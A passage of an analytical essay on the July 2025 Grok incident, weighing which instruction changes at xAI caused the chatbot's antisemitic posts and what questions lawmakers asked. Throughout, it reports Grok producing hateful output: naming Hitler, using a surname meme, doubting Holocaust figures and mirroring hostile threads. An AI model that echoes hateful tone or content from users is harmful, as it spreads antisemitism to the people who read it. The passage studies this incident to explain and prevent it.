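The second row refers to instructions that xAI published, which told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates the change to the weekend of 4 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated it to Monday 7 July. Either way, two sets of instructions had changed within days of each other.

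xAI's experiments may have separated their effects. If the company removed the old lines while leaving the new public ones in place, and the hateful replies stopped, then the old lines were necessary. They may still have needed the new ones to produce the full effect. The quoted statement doesn't say which combinations xAI tried, how many posts it tested or how often the replies changed.

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness that xAI blamed does not appear in the history of its published instructions. An outsider who applied change analysis to that history would therefore have identified the new public instructions as the cause and missed the lines that xAI considered responsible. To find those lines, the outsider would need a record of everything the model received, including instructions added by other code.

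The question about timing also assumes that Grok was behaving acceptably before 8 July. The Forward, an American Jewish news outlet, reports that Grok blamed "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" on Sunday 6 July. The code change came a day later, so it can't have caused that post. The new public instructions could have, but only if the earlier of their two reported dates is right. Czopek recounts that in May, Grok had also expressed unfounded doubts about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. A better question would be why Grok's antisemitism became so much more overt on 8 July. xAI's explanation fits that question, as long as it isn't taken to explain the earlier posts too.

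It is harder to explain why Grok was antisemitic rather than just rude. None of the three lines that xAI quoted mentions Jews or Hitler, and a chatbot could follow all of them by being sarcastic. Hateful threads partly explain it, since a reply that reflects the tone of a hateful post is likely to be hateful too. Musk similarly wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But some of the posts contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

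Experts Czopek interviewed suggested that training on posts from X had played a role. That could explain how Grok was able to produce a meme about Jewish surnames, which it used in reply to an account named Steinberg. But X also contains plenty of ordinary insults, so training on its posts doesn't by itself explain why Grok replied with the meme instead of one of those. xAI could investigate by restoring the 8 July instructions and rerunning the thread with a different surname. If the reply were merely rude, the surname would be part of the explanation. If it were still antisemitic, xAI could change the hostile posts next.

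On 8 July, a user asked Grok which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and it named Hitler. According to The Forward, Grok answered the same question with Nelson Mandela the next morning. The two answers make a poor comparison because Grok's account had by then announced action against hate speech, and the second request may have lacked the thread that preceded the first. We can't tell from the answers whether the instructions, the new restrictions or the thread mattered most.

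Lawmakers wanted a different kind of explanation. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks whether xAI saw signs of antisemitism before releasing its updates and, if so, why it released them. OpenAI answered the same question about GPT-4o, with a delayed release as the foil. A list of faulty instructions doesn't answer it. It would also help to know why the old instructions were still in the code and whether anybody tested the change that reactivated them. In May, after an earlier incident, xAI had promised that employees would not be able to change Grok's instructions without review.

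However, the letter asks about an update of 4 July, while xAI blamed a code change made three days later. xAI could describe every test it ran before 4 July without saying whether it had tested the later change.
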